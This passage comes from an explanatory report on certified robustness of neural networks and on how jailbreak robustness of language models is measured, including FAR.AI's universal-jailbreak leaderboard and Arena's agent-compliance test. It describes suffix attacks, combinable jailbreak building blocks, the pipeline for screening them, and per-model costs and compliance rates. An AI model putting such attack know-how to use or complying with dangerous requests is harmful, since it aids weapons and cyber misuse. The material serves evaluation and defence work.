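The radii are in the ℓ2 norm and guarantee much smaller radii in ℓ∞, especially for large images. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 3/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to a single run, so the defender has to run the network many times for each decision.

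### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. The same network can give slightly different scores on two machines, and if the proven margin is tiny, rounding can change the label.

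In 2020, Jia and Rinard exploited this to find images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared them safe. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that such a verifier missed. A verifier can round every bound outwards so that rounding never makes a range too narrow. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Even then, the proof covers only the version of the network that the verifier analysed. If a developer later compresses the weights to 8 bits to save memory, the compressed network needs a new proof.

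The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits, as long as they stayed within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. For 2026, the organisers required every input to satisfy the limits exactly and ran it through one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't establish what result another machine would produce.

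Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers, and α,β-CROWN for one. The penalties cover invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. α,β-CROWN's error was on a benchmark of networks with counterexamples that common attacks have trouble finding. One remedy is to make each tool output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Researchers are working on this, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

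### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier needs a mathematical statement to prove. Some properties are easy to state this way, such as "the label stays the same under every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255". Proving that a network recognises every stop sign would require an exact definition of which grids of pixels show a stop sign, and networks are used for this task largely because no one has such a definition.

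Formal properties are most useful when the inputs have a direct physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can therefore write rules that cover whole regions of possible encounters. Some proofs that a network follows such a rule originally took days. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about whether a given network follows a given rule, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

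For images, researchers sometimes use a second network to describe realistic changes. One competition benchmark attaches an image generator to a digit classifier, and the task is to determine whether the classifier correctly labels every slanted digit that the generator can produce within certain limits. A proof covers only those generated digits, which may leave out some real handwriting. Another benchmark models a camera moving through a room. This is closer to a physical threat, but the regions are tiny, with movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

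### Certificates for language models

None of the 2026 benchmarks asks for a proof about the text that a language model writes. The closest is safeNLP, which concerns small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. The benchmark's creators built it in four steps:

1. They took a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
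2. They used a separate language model to convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contained all of these lists.
4. They asked whether the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions. It proved 418 and found counterexamples for 662. A proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new rephrasing might fall outside the box, and the proof would not apply to it. A counterexample, in turn, might be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

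Other certificates cover the text itself but allow only narrow changes. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defense against attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. Suppose the attacker can add up to 20 tokens. The defender runs a safety filter on the full message and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing the last 1 to 20 tokens, and blocks the message if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so if the filter catches that request on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

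The proof is simple and holds for any filter that always gives the same answer to the same text. However, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, or a request that the filter would have missed even without the attack. Checking more versions also gives the filter more chances to block a harmless message. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly. Removing up to three tokens from a 100-token message gives 166,751 versions.

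## Can robustness be built into a model's architecture?

Erase-and-check works with any filter because its guarantee comes from the procedure, not from anything the filter has learned. Similarly, some networks have properties that follow from the arrangement of their layers and hold for every setting of the weights. For example, if a network's last step converts scores into probabilities, the outputs always add up to 1.

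Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness. It moves the weights towards values that resist attack, but later training can move them away again. A filter in front of a model doesn't change the model, so it gives no further protection against an attack that gets past it.

An architecture alone also cannot guarantee robust accuracy, because an untrained network with random weights has the same architecture as the trained one and gets most answers wrong. An architecture can only cap the influence of something the attacker controls, such as a small change to the input, one region of an image or one training example. Training still has to make the model favor the correct answer over the others by a large enough margin that this capped influence cannot change the result.

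### Lipschitz networks

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Under the ℓ2 norm,

length of the change in the scores ≤ L × length of the change in the input.

Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin m. To change the label, an attacker must lower the top score by some amount a and raise the runner-up's by some amount b, with a + b at least m. The length of that change is at least √(a² + b²), which is smallest when a and b are both m/2. It then equals m/√2. The input has to move at least 1/L times as far, so the label is safe within a radius of

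R = m ÷ (√2 × L).

With a constant of 1 and a margin of 0.5, the attacker has to move each of the two scores by 0.25. That is a change of length 0.35, so R is about 0.35.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of research on these networks, emphasises that the certificate takes little computation. Once L is known, one ordinary run of the network gives both the label and the radius. Randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

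A margin doesn't indicate how robust a network is unless its Lipschitz constant is also known. For one CIFAR-10 picture in Brau and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture. Chiron and colleagues show that rescaling the scores leaves the radius unchanged, because it multiplies the margin and the constant by the same factor.

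### Why multiplying layer constants fails

Finding a trained network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the constants of its layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input, and for ReLU it is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same direction as much as it can. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1. For a margin of 10, the true constant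 gives a radius of about 7, while the product gives 0.000007, less than a five-hundredth of one brightness step.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. They rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so each has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any stack of them. Designers have found several ways to keep a network's weights orthogonal or nearly so:

- Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty to the training loss that grows as a matrix departs from orthogonality. The result is only close to orthogonal, so this is a property that training encourages.
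- Later designs calculate each matrix from free parameters with a formula that can only return an orthogonal one. An example is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix, θᵀ is θ flipped across its diagonal and exp is the matrix exponential. If θ is 2 by 2, only the difference between its two off-diagonal entries survives the subtraction, and the formula returns a rotation by that angle. Training can set θ to anything and the layer will still preserve length.
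- Other designs start with orthogonal matrices and use a training algorithm that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another. The guarantee then depends on the algorithm as well as the architecture.

A constant of 1 doesn't make the certificates large. If training ignores the margins, the radii will be valid but close to zero. Developers therefore use losses such as

max(0, √2 × L × ε − m),

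which stays above zero until the radius reaches ε. For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the margin has to reach 0.71.

### LipNeXt and its predecessors

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) introduced the largest of these networks. Earlier designs used much of their computation to ensure that convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, preserved length. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to each channel separately preserves length only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

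These are Hu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at two ℓ2 radii:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
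| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy at the smaller radius has risen by 20 points in five years, and a good part of the gain comes from extra data. Training on generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points, while LipNeXt, at a similar size and with the same data, scored 0.6 points higher than BRONet. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

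ImageNet has been the main weakness of Lipschitz networks:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

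The largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet about one-twentieth its size that was trained with generated images. LipNeXt has a clearer lead at larger radii. A separately trained LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters had 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 18.8%.

All these radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 steps, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step. Randomized smoothing has reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, which is more than three times as large. Lipschitz networks are therefore most useful when there is no time to run a model thousands of times per input, as smoothing requires, or when a probabilistic guarantee is not enough.

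Labelling every pixel of a street scene is one such task. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built Lipschitz networks for it and calculated certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing. Each pixel has its own radius, and to change several labels, the attacker needs a budget whose square is at least the sum of those pixels' squared radii. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the attacker has a budget of 0.25, whose square is 0.0625. The two smallest squared radii add up to 0.05, and adding the third gives 0.09, so at most two labels can change.

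### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) dispute researchers' long-held suspicion that Lipschitz networks are less accurate because the constraint prevents them from representing complicated functions. They argue that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with a constant of 1 and the same labels. They also trained a constrained network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only have memorised. In their view, much of the accuracy gap comes from leaving the loss's temperature setting at its default value. With a better setting, a small constrained network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

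The case for a real loss of expressive power is strongest under the ℓ∞ norm, where the usual way to get a Lipschitz constant of 1 is to require the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights to sum to at most 1. Suppose a single-layer network has to detect whether any of d inputs is on. At least one of its d weights must be no larger than 1/d, so switching on that input alone raises the score by at most 1/d. The network therefore cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) both for that input pattern and for the one with every input off. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this limit is 1/6,144.

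In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that adding more layers of this type does not help, although a radius of 1/2 is possible in principle. Taking the maximum of the inputs achieves this radius, because the maximum rises from 0 to 1 when any input does, while its Lipschitz constant stays at 1. They built this kind of operation into SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy (40.39%) in the earlier comparison at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

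The two results are compatible. Béthune and colleagues' rescaling preserves the labels but leaves the radius as small as it was, so it shows only that a constant of 1 permits complicated decision boundaries. Zhang and colleagues show that some architectures cannot combine such boundaries with large radii. In practice, models built for robustness are still much less accurate on hard tasks. LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while the best ordinary model in *VanillaBench* reaches about 91%.

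Attention layers are a further obstacle. Transformers use them to relate the parts of an input to one another, and most language models are transformers. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that it calculates from products of the input with itself, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, and no finite constant bounds it for all inputs. The function x² behaves similarly, with a slope of 2 at x = 1 and 2,000 at x = 1,000. Replacing the products with squared distances gives a finite constant, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They describe a first step for text classifiers, a certificate that counts edits to the input instead of measuring a distance between images.

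### When the constant is wrong

The certificate divides by L, so a program that underestimates L overstates every radius. The power method, a common way to calculate a matrix's constant, approaches the true value from below and gives an underestimate if it stops early. Researchers found flaws that an attacker could exploit in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known design. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more digits than valid certificates would allow.

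Rounding errors can undermine these guarantees, as they can those of verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that calculated without any rounding. An attacker who controlled the weights could make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. To fix this, Murray bounds the rounding error separately, over the whole region that the certificate covers. LipNeXt trains in low precision and approximates the steps that keep its matrices orthogonal, correcting the accumulated error once per pass through the data, so its figures depend on that arithmetic as well as on the theorem.

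### Limiting what one region can influence

A Lipschitz certificate offers no protection against stickers. A square patch on 2% of an ImageNet picture covers about 3,000 colour values, and changing them all from black to white moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 55, while the largest radius in LipNeXt's ImageNet tests was 1. Defences against patches therefore use a different threat model, in which the attacker can put anything inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the image.

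In most deep networks, each feature in the later layers depends on nearly the whole image, so a small patch can corrupt all of them. PatchGuard, from 2021, uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small window of the image. Suppose the windows are 17 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide can overlap at most six window positions in each direction, or 36 of the 676 windows. The patch leaves every other feature unchanged, whatever the network's weights. PatchGuard then masks suspicious features so that a few corrupted ones cannot outweigh the rest.

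Small windows also prevent any feature from capturing an object's overall shape. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists one version of PatchGuard at 54.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoided this cost by masking the image instead of the features, which works with any classifier. The defender prepares a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, masks of width p + s − 1 are enough. The defence then works as follows:

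1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each label that differs from the majority. Keep the mask that produced it and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all of these two-mask images get the same label again, return it.
3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. In the first round, some mask covers the patch and removes everything the attacker changed, so at least one label is correct and the labels cannot all agree on a wrong one. A wrong label must come from a mask that missed the patch. In the second round, some mask covers the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes because the mask that produced it has already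 removed the patch.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Lyu and colleagues report 84.8% clean accuracy for the same classifier without a defence, so PatchCleanser reduced clean accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The condition about pairs of masks is much harder to meet for road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. An ordinarily trained network had 96.1% clean accuracy with the defence but only 4.8% certified accuracy. One mask covers about 8% of the picture, and if it hides the number on a speed limit sign, limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the network on images with pairs of masks applied raised certified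 accuracy to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 93.7%. The masking procedure supplied the guarantee in both cases, but it could certify few images until the network was trained to meet its condition.

Saxena and colleagues also ran an attack, and the better-trained network stayed correct on 85.7% of images. They aimed the attack at the network without its defence, so 85.7% is a loose upper bound. Accuracy against the worst possible patch is between 60.0% and 85.7%. The study used 2,000 test images, one training run per setting and digital patches instead of printed stickers.

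Certified accuracy on test images doesn't tell a user whether to trust a particular answer after deployment. PatchCleanser certifies clean images, but an incoming image may already have a patch on it. Such masking defences certify an image only if the classifier gives it the same label with and without masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that these defences therefore cannot certify an image once a patch has changed its unmasked label, even if they recover the correct one. MRCert applies up to four masks at once to detect whether the image already has a patch. It achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, where the best earlier masking defence certified none. Lipschitz certificates don't have this problem. If the certified radius around the altered image is at least as large as the attacker's change,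 the original image lies inside it and has the same label.

### Voting against poisoned data

None of these caps applies to an attacker who tampers with the training data, because such an attacker can influence every weight in the network. In 2020 Levine and Feizi proposed deep partition aggregation, which caps the influence of each training example:

1. Assign each example to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on the example itself, so that adding or removing one example never moves another.
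2. Train a separate model on each group, with a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
3. Label a new input by a vote among the k models.

Each example that the attacker adds or removes affects only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. Replacing an example counts as a removal and an addition, so it can affect two groups. The guarantee does not depend on what the poisoned examples look like or how the models learn.

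Suppose 25 spam filters vote on a message, with 15 for "spam" and 10 for "legitimate". One poisoned example can change at most one vote, which cuts the lead by up to two. Two examples could therefore narrow the count to 13 to 12, and "spam" would still win, but a third could make it 12 to 13. The label is certified against two added or removed examples. In general, a label that leads by g votes is safe against t such examples as long as g is greater than 2t.

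To tolerate 100 poisoned examples, the winner needs a lead of at least 201 votes, which requires at least 201 models. Adding models leaves less training data for each. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 250 models, for example, would give each one 200 images. Models trained on less data are weaker and disagree more, which shrinks the lead. The guarantee is useful against an attacker who can add only a few examples, but it is poorly suited to language models, because they need enormous amounts of text and their attackers may control many web pages.

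### Combining networks with rules

Neural-symbolic systems combine a network with explicit rules. A network might turn a camera image into a symbol such as "stop sign", and a program might then apply the rule "brake at a stop sign". Engineers can prove that the program always follows the rule, but the proof doesn't cover whether the symbol is correct. If stickers on a stop sign make the network output "speed limit sign", the program will apply the rule for speed limit signs, and the proof will still hold.

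Rules that do not depend on the network's output give a stronger guarantee. For example, a maximum speed fixed in the software holds however badly the network errs. A certificate that no input change within a given radius can alter the network's output symbol also covers the action the program takes based on that symbol.

Designers can also make the program check the network's output against other evidence, for example by rejecting a "speed limit" label if the sign has eight sides or the label contradicts a map. The attacker then has to defeat both the network and the check. This may make attacks much harder, but designers can only find out how much harder by testing, unless they can bound what the attacker can do to the other evidence.

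### Costs and gaps

Each design protects against one threat model, and its guarantee says nothing about the others:

| Design | What it caps | Main cost | Attacks outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | Effect of a small change to the input | Clean accuracy, especially on ImageNet | Stickers, larger changes, poisoning |
| PatchGuard | Number of features one patch can reach | Clean accuracy | Changes across the whole image, larger patches, poisoning |
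| PatchCleanser | Effect of one patch of a stated size | Up to 666 runs per image with 36 masks | Changes across the whole image, larger patches, poisoning |
| Partition aggregation | Votes that one training example can change | Many models, each with little data | Any change to the input after training |
| Network with rules | Actions that a given symbol can trigger | Writing rules that cover the task | Anything that makes the network report the wrong symbol |

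A developer can combine some of these approaches. If the 25 voting models were Lipschitz networks, the defender could count only the winning votes whose certificates cover the attacker's change to the input, and treat the other winning votes as votes for the rival. Any remaining lead would hold against poisoning and small input changes together. But each model would lose accuracy both from the Lipschitz constraint and from having less training data.

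None of the guarantees against altered inputs covers jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can be any text. Even a small Lipschitz constant would guarantee that a language model gives similar answers only for similar inputs, and a request disguised in a new way may be nothing like the one the model has learned to refuse.

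## How is the robustness of language models measured?

A perturbation budget doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because they have no original prompt to stay close to. Even when there are two prompts, the number of words that differ is a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a translation keeps the meaning even though nearly every word changes.

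Evaluators of language models measure how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take. Both measures depend on who attacked the model, with what methods and for how long, as well as on the model itself.

### Attack success rate

For jailbreaks, the usual definition is

attack success rate = number of harmful requests that the attacker got answered ÷ number of harmful requests tried.

For prompt injection, the evaluator counts scenarios in which the agent carried out the hidden instructions.

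*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate usually measures the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts on each of 50 requests, and 20 of the requests get one harmful answer each. The attack success rate is 40%, although only 20 of the 5,000 attempts worked. Other evaluators would report 0.4% under the same name.

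Like empirical robust accuracy, an attack success rate covers only the attacks that the evaluator ran. Without a proven upper bound on the success rate of any possible attack, evaluators can check a low rate only by running more attacks.

### The requests and the grader

A success rate is meaningful only if the model should have refused the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. The models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak, which made the models look very unsafe. But some of the requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

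Someone also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so evaluators use a grader, typically another language model. Graders make two kinds of error, and the measured rate reflects both:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. With the first model, it catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The grader's errors alone make the second model look much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues, who give this example, cite a real case in which graders often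 mistook one older Claude model's style of safe answer for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. To compare models fairly, an evaluator therefore has to check the grader's errors on each model separately, even when using the same grader for all of them.

### How repetition changes the rate

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the attacker sends it again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

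1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1%, that comes to 63% over 100 attempts. But p is rarely the same for every request, and the average alone doesn't determine the result. In each row of this table, the average chance per attempt is 1%:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 2% for half the requests, none for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
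| Certain for one request in 100, none for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeated attempts raise the success rate less when the successes are concentrated in a few requests. An evaluator who has tried each request once cannot tell the rows apart, so the success rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the rate for 100 attempts.

A test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models, shows how repeating a request raises the chance that a model complies at least once. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 models with downloadable weights, working as agents in a sandbox with no internet connection. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and carried out 68.3% of the requests at least once. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request,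 the second figure would have been about 95%. The model evidently refused some requests almost every time and carried out others about half the time. On average, the 15 models complied in about 15% of runs and carried out 28.8% of the requests at least once.

One attack can also look better than another because it was tried more times. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its new attack and 31% for an established one, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the established one had a single try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests described above to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with no jailbreak, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the grader counted as a success. They had set the model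 to give unusually varied answers, and many of the requests were not very harmful, so the result is little evidence of danger. It does show that an elaborate attack should have to beat plain repetition before its success is credited to its design.

### What zero successes can show

If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent trials and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing no successes is about 5%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

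An attack success rate of 0.3% is still useful to a patient attacker, who would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 231 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the attacker will do. If the 1,000 trials are ten requests repeated 100 times each, they are good evidence about those ten requests but a sample of only ten from all the requests an attacker might choose. Zero successes in ten is compatible with up to 26% of requests being vulnerable. Failures with one family of attacks, however many, also do not limit the success rate of another family, which is why defences with reported attack success rates near zero could still fail against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

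### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, published a comparison of four leading models in July 2026 that tried to measure both success and cost. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse across a whole domain instead of finding a new one for each request. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the procedure:

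1. Collect 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They can be combined into more than 100 million distinct attacks, or variants.
2. Draw 1,000 variants at random, and have one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.
3. Try every variant on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. For each model and domain, keep the variants that succeed on at least four.
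4. Try the remaining variants on 24 new requests in that domain, and keep those that succeed on at least 12.
5. Try what is left on all 72 requests in the domain. A variant that succeeds on at least 54 of them, or 75%, is a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The early screens save most of the expense and reject few high-scoring variants. A variant that the grader would score at 75% has about a 3% chance of failing the first screen.

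Half of the 360 requests are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and two specialists reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful. These are the results, counting a variant if it was universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
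|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The table shows results as of July, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The difference also varied by domain. In biology, no variant was universal for any of the four models.

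The tests measured each company's whole service, including any filters around the model. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Anthropic's service blocked all of these before Claude Fable 5 produced any text. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each.

### What the dollar figures mean

Each cost in the table is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a lower cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain.

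An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and 63 variants of the same idea are not 63 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a single attacker would spend:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of variants tried before one works × attempts per variant.

They raised the second factor when the successful variants were close copies of one another. The third factor depends on how the attacker tests variants. An attacker who screens each variant on eight requests, then confirms only the promising ones on about 100, would spend an estimated $206 on Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. Running the full confirmation on every variant would raise the estimate to $954.

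The figures for the same model in the same domain, $24, $206 and $954, vary too much to be treated as actual prices. They are still useful for comparing models, because the models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. They also apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks variants at random. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so someone with that expert's experience would typically need only one or two tries.

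The "over $14,000" comes from the rule of three. With no successes, the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replaced zero with three, the largest number of successes that the test could plausibly have missed. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the true share that work is probably below one in 333, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 variants. The lower limit is $14,200 for every combination of model and domain with no universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Because this limit reflects the amount of testing, it can't be used to tell which of these models is stronger.

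The limit applies only to random search within the same pool of variants. The pool may contain no working variants. But if just under one in 333 variants worked, a pool of 100 million would still contain roughly 300,000 working ones, and a skilled attacker might find one for much less than $14,000.

### Errors and omissions in the leaderboard

An automated grader counted an answer as a success only if the answer complied with the request, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful content listed in advance for that request. To test the grader, FAR.AI staff graded 600 answers by hand. The grader agreed with them on 89%. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, with the most misses (33%) in biology.

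A grader with these errors makes models look safer than they are. If the same error rates applied to a jailbreak that actually worked on 85% of requests, it would score about 65% and miss the threshold. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the staff deliberately sampled a high share of answers that the grader had counted as successes, and the error rates may not apply to other samples.

The share of successful jailbreaks that the grader missed is unknown for the best-defended models. The staff read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks, so these answers could not show how often the grader misses one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not in the sample. No one checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The staff who read them were not specialists in the five domains and looked only for answers specific enough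 for a specialist to assess.

Timm and colleagues' largest omission was deliberate, as they left out every attack that uses the live model's responses to improve the next attempt. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but running them for every variant and request would have cost too much. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore evidence about fixed attacks in a chat, not about a persistent attacker who adapts or a model working as an agent.

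### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* alongside the results. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered variant built from these techniques can reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any leading developer can meet this requirement, because others already use the necessary defences in their products and have described them publicly.

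A model that fails the standard is open to attacks that its competitors already stop, but one that passes has only resisted a sample of common attacks and may still be vulnerable to others. An AutoAttack score for image classifiers is similar in this respect. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, and it plans to revise the standard as attacks improve.

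### Counting the attacker's effort

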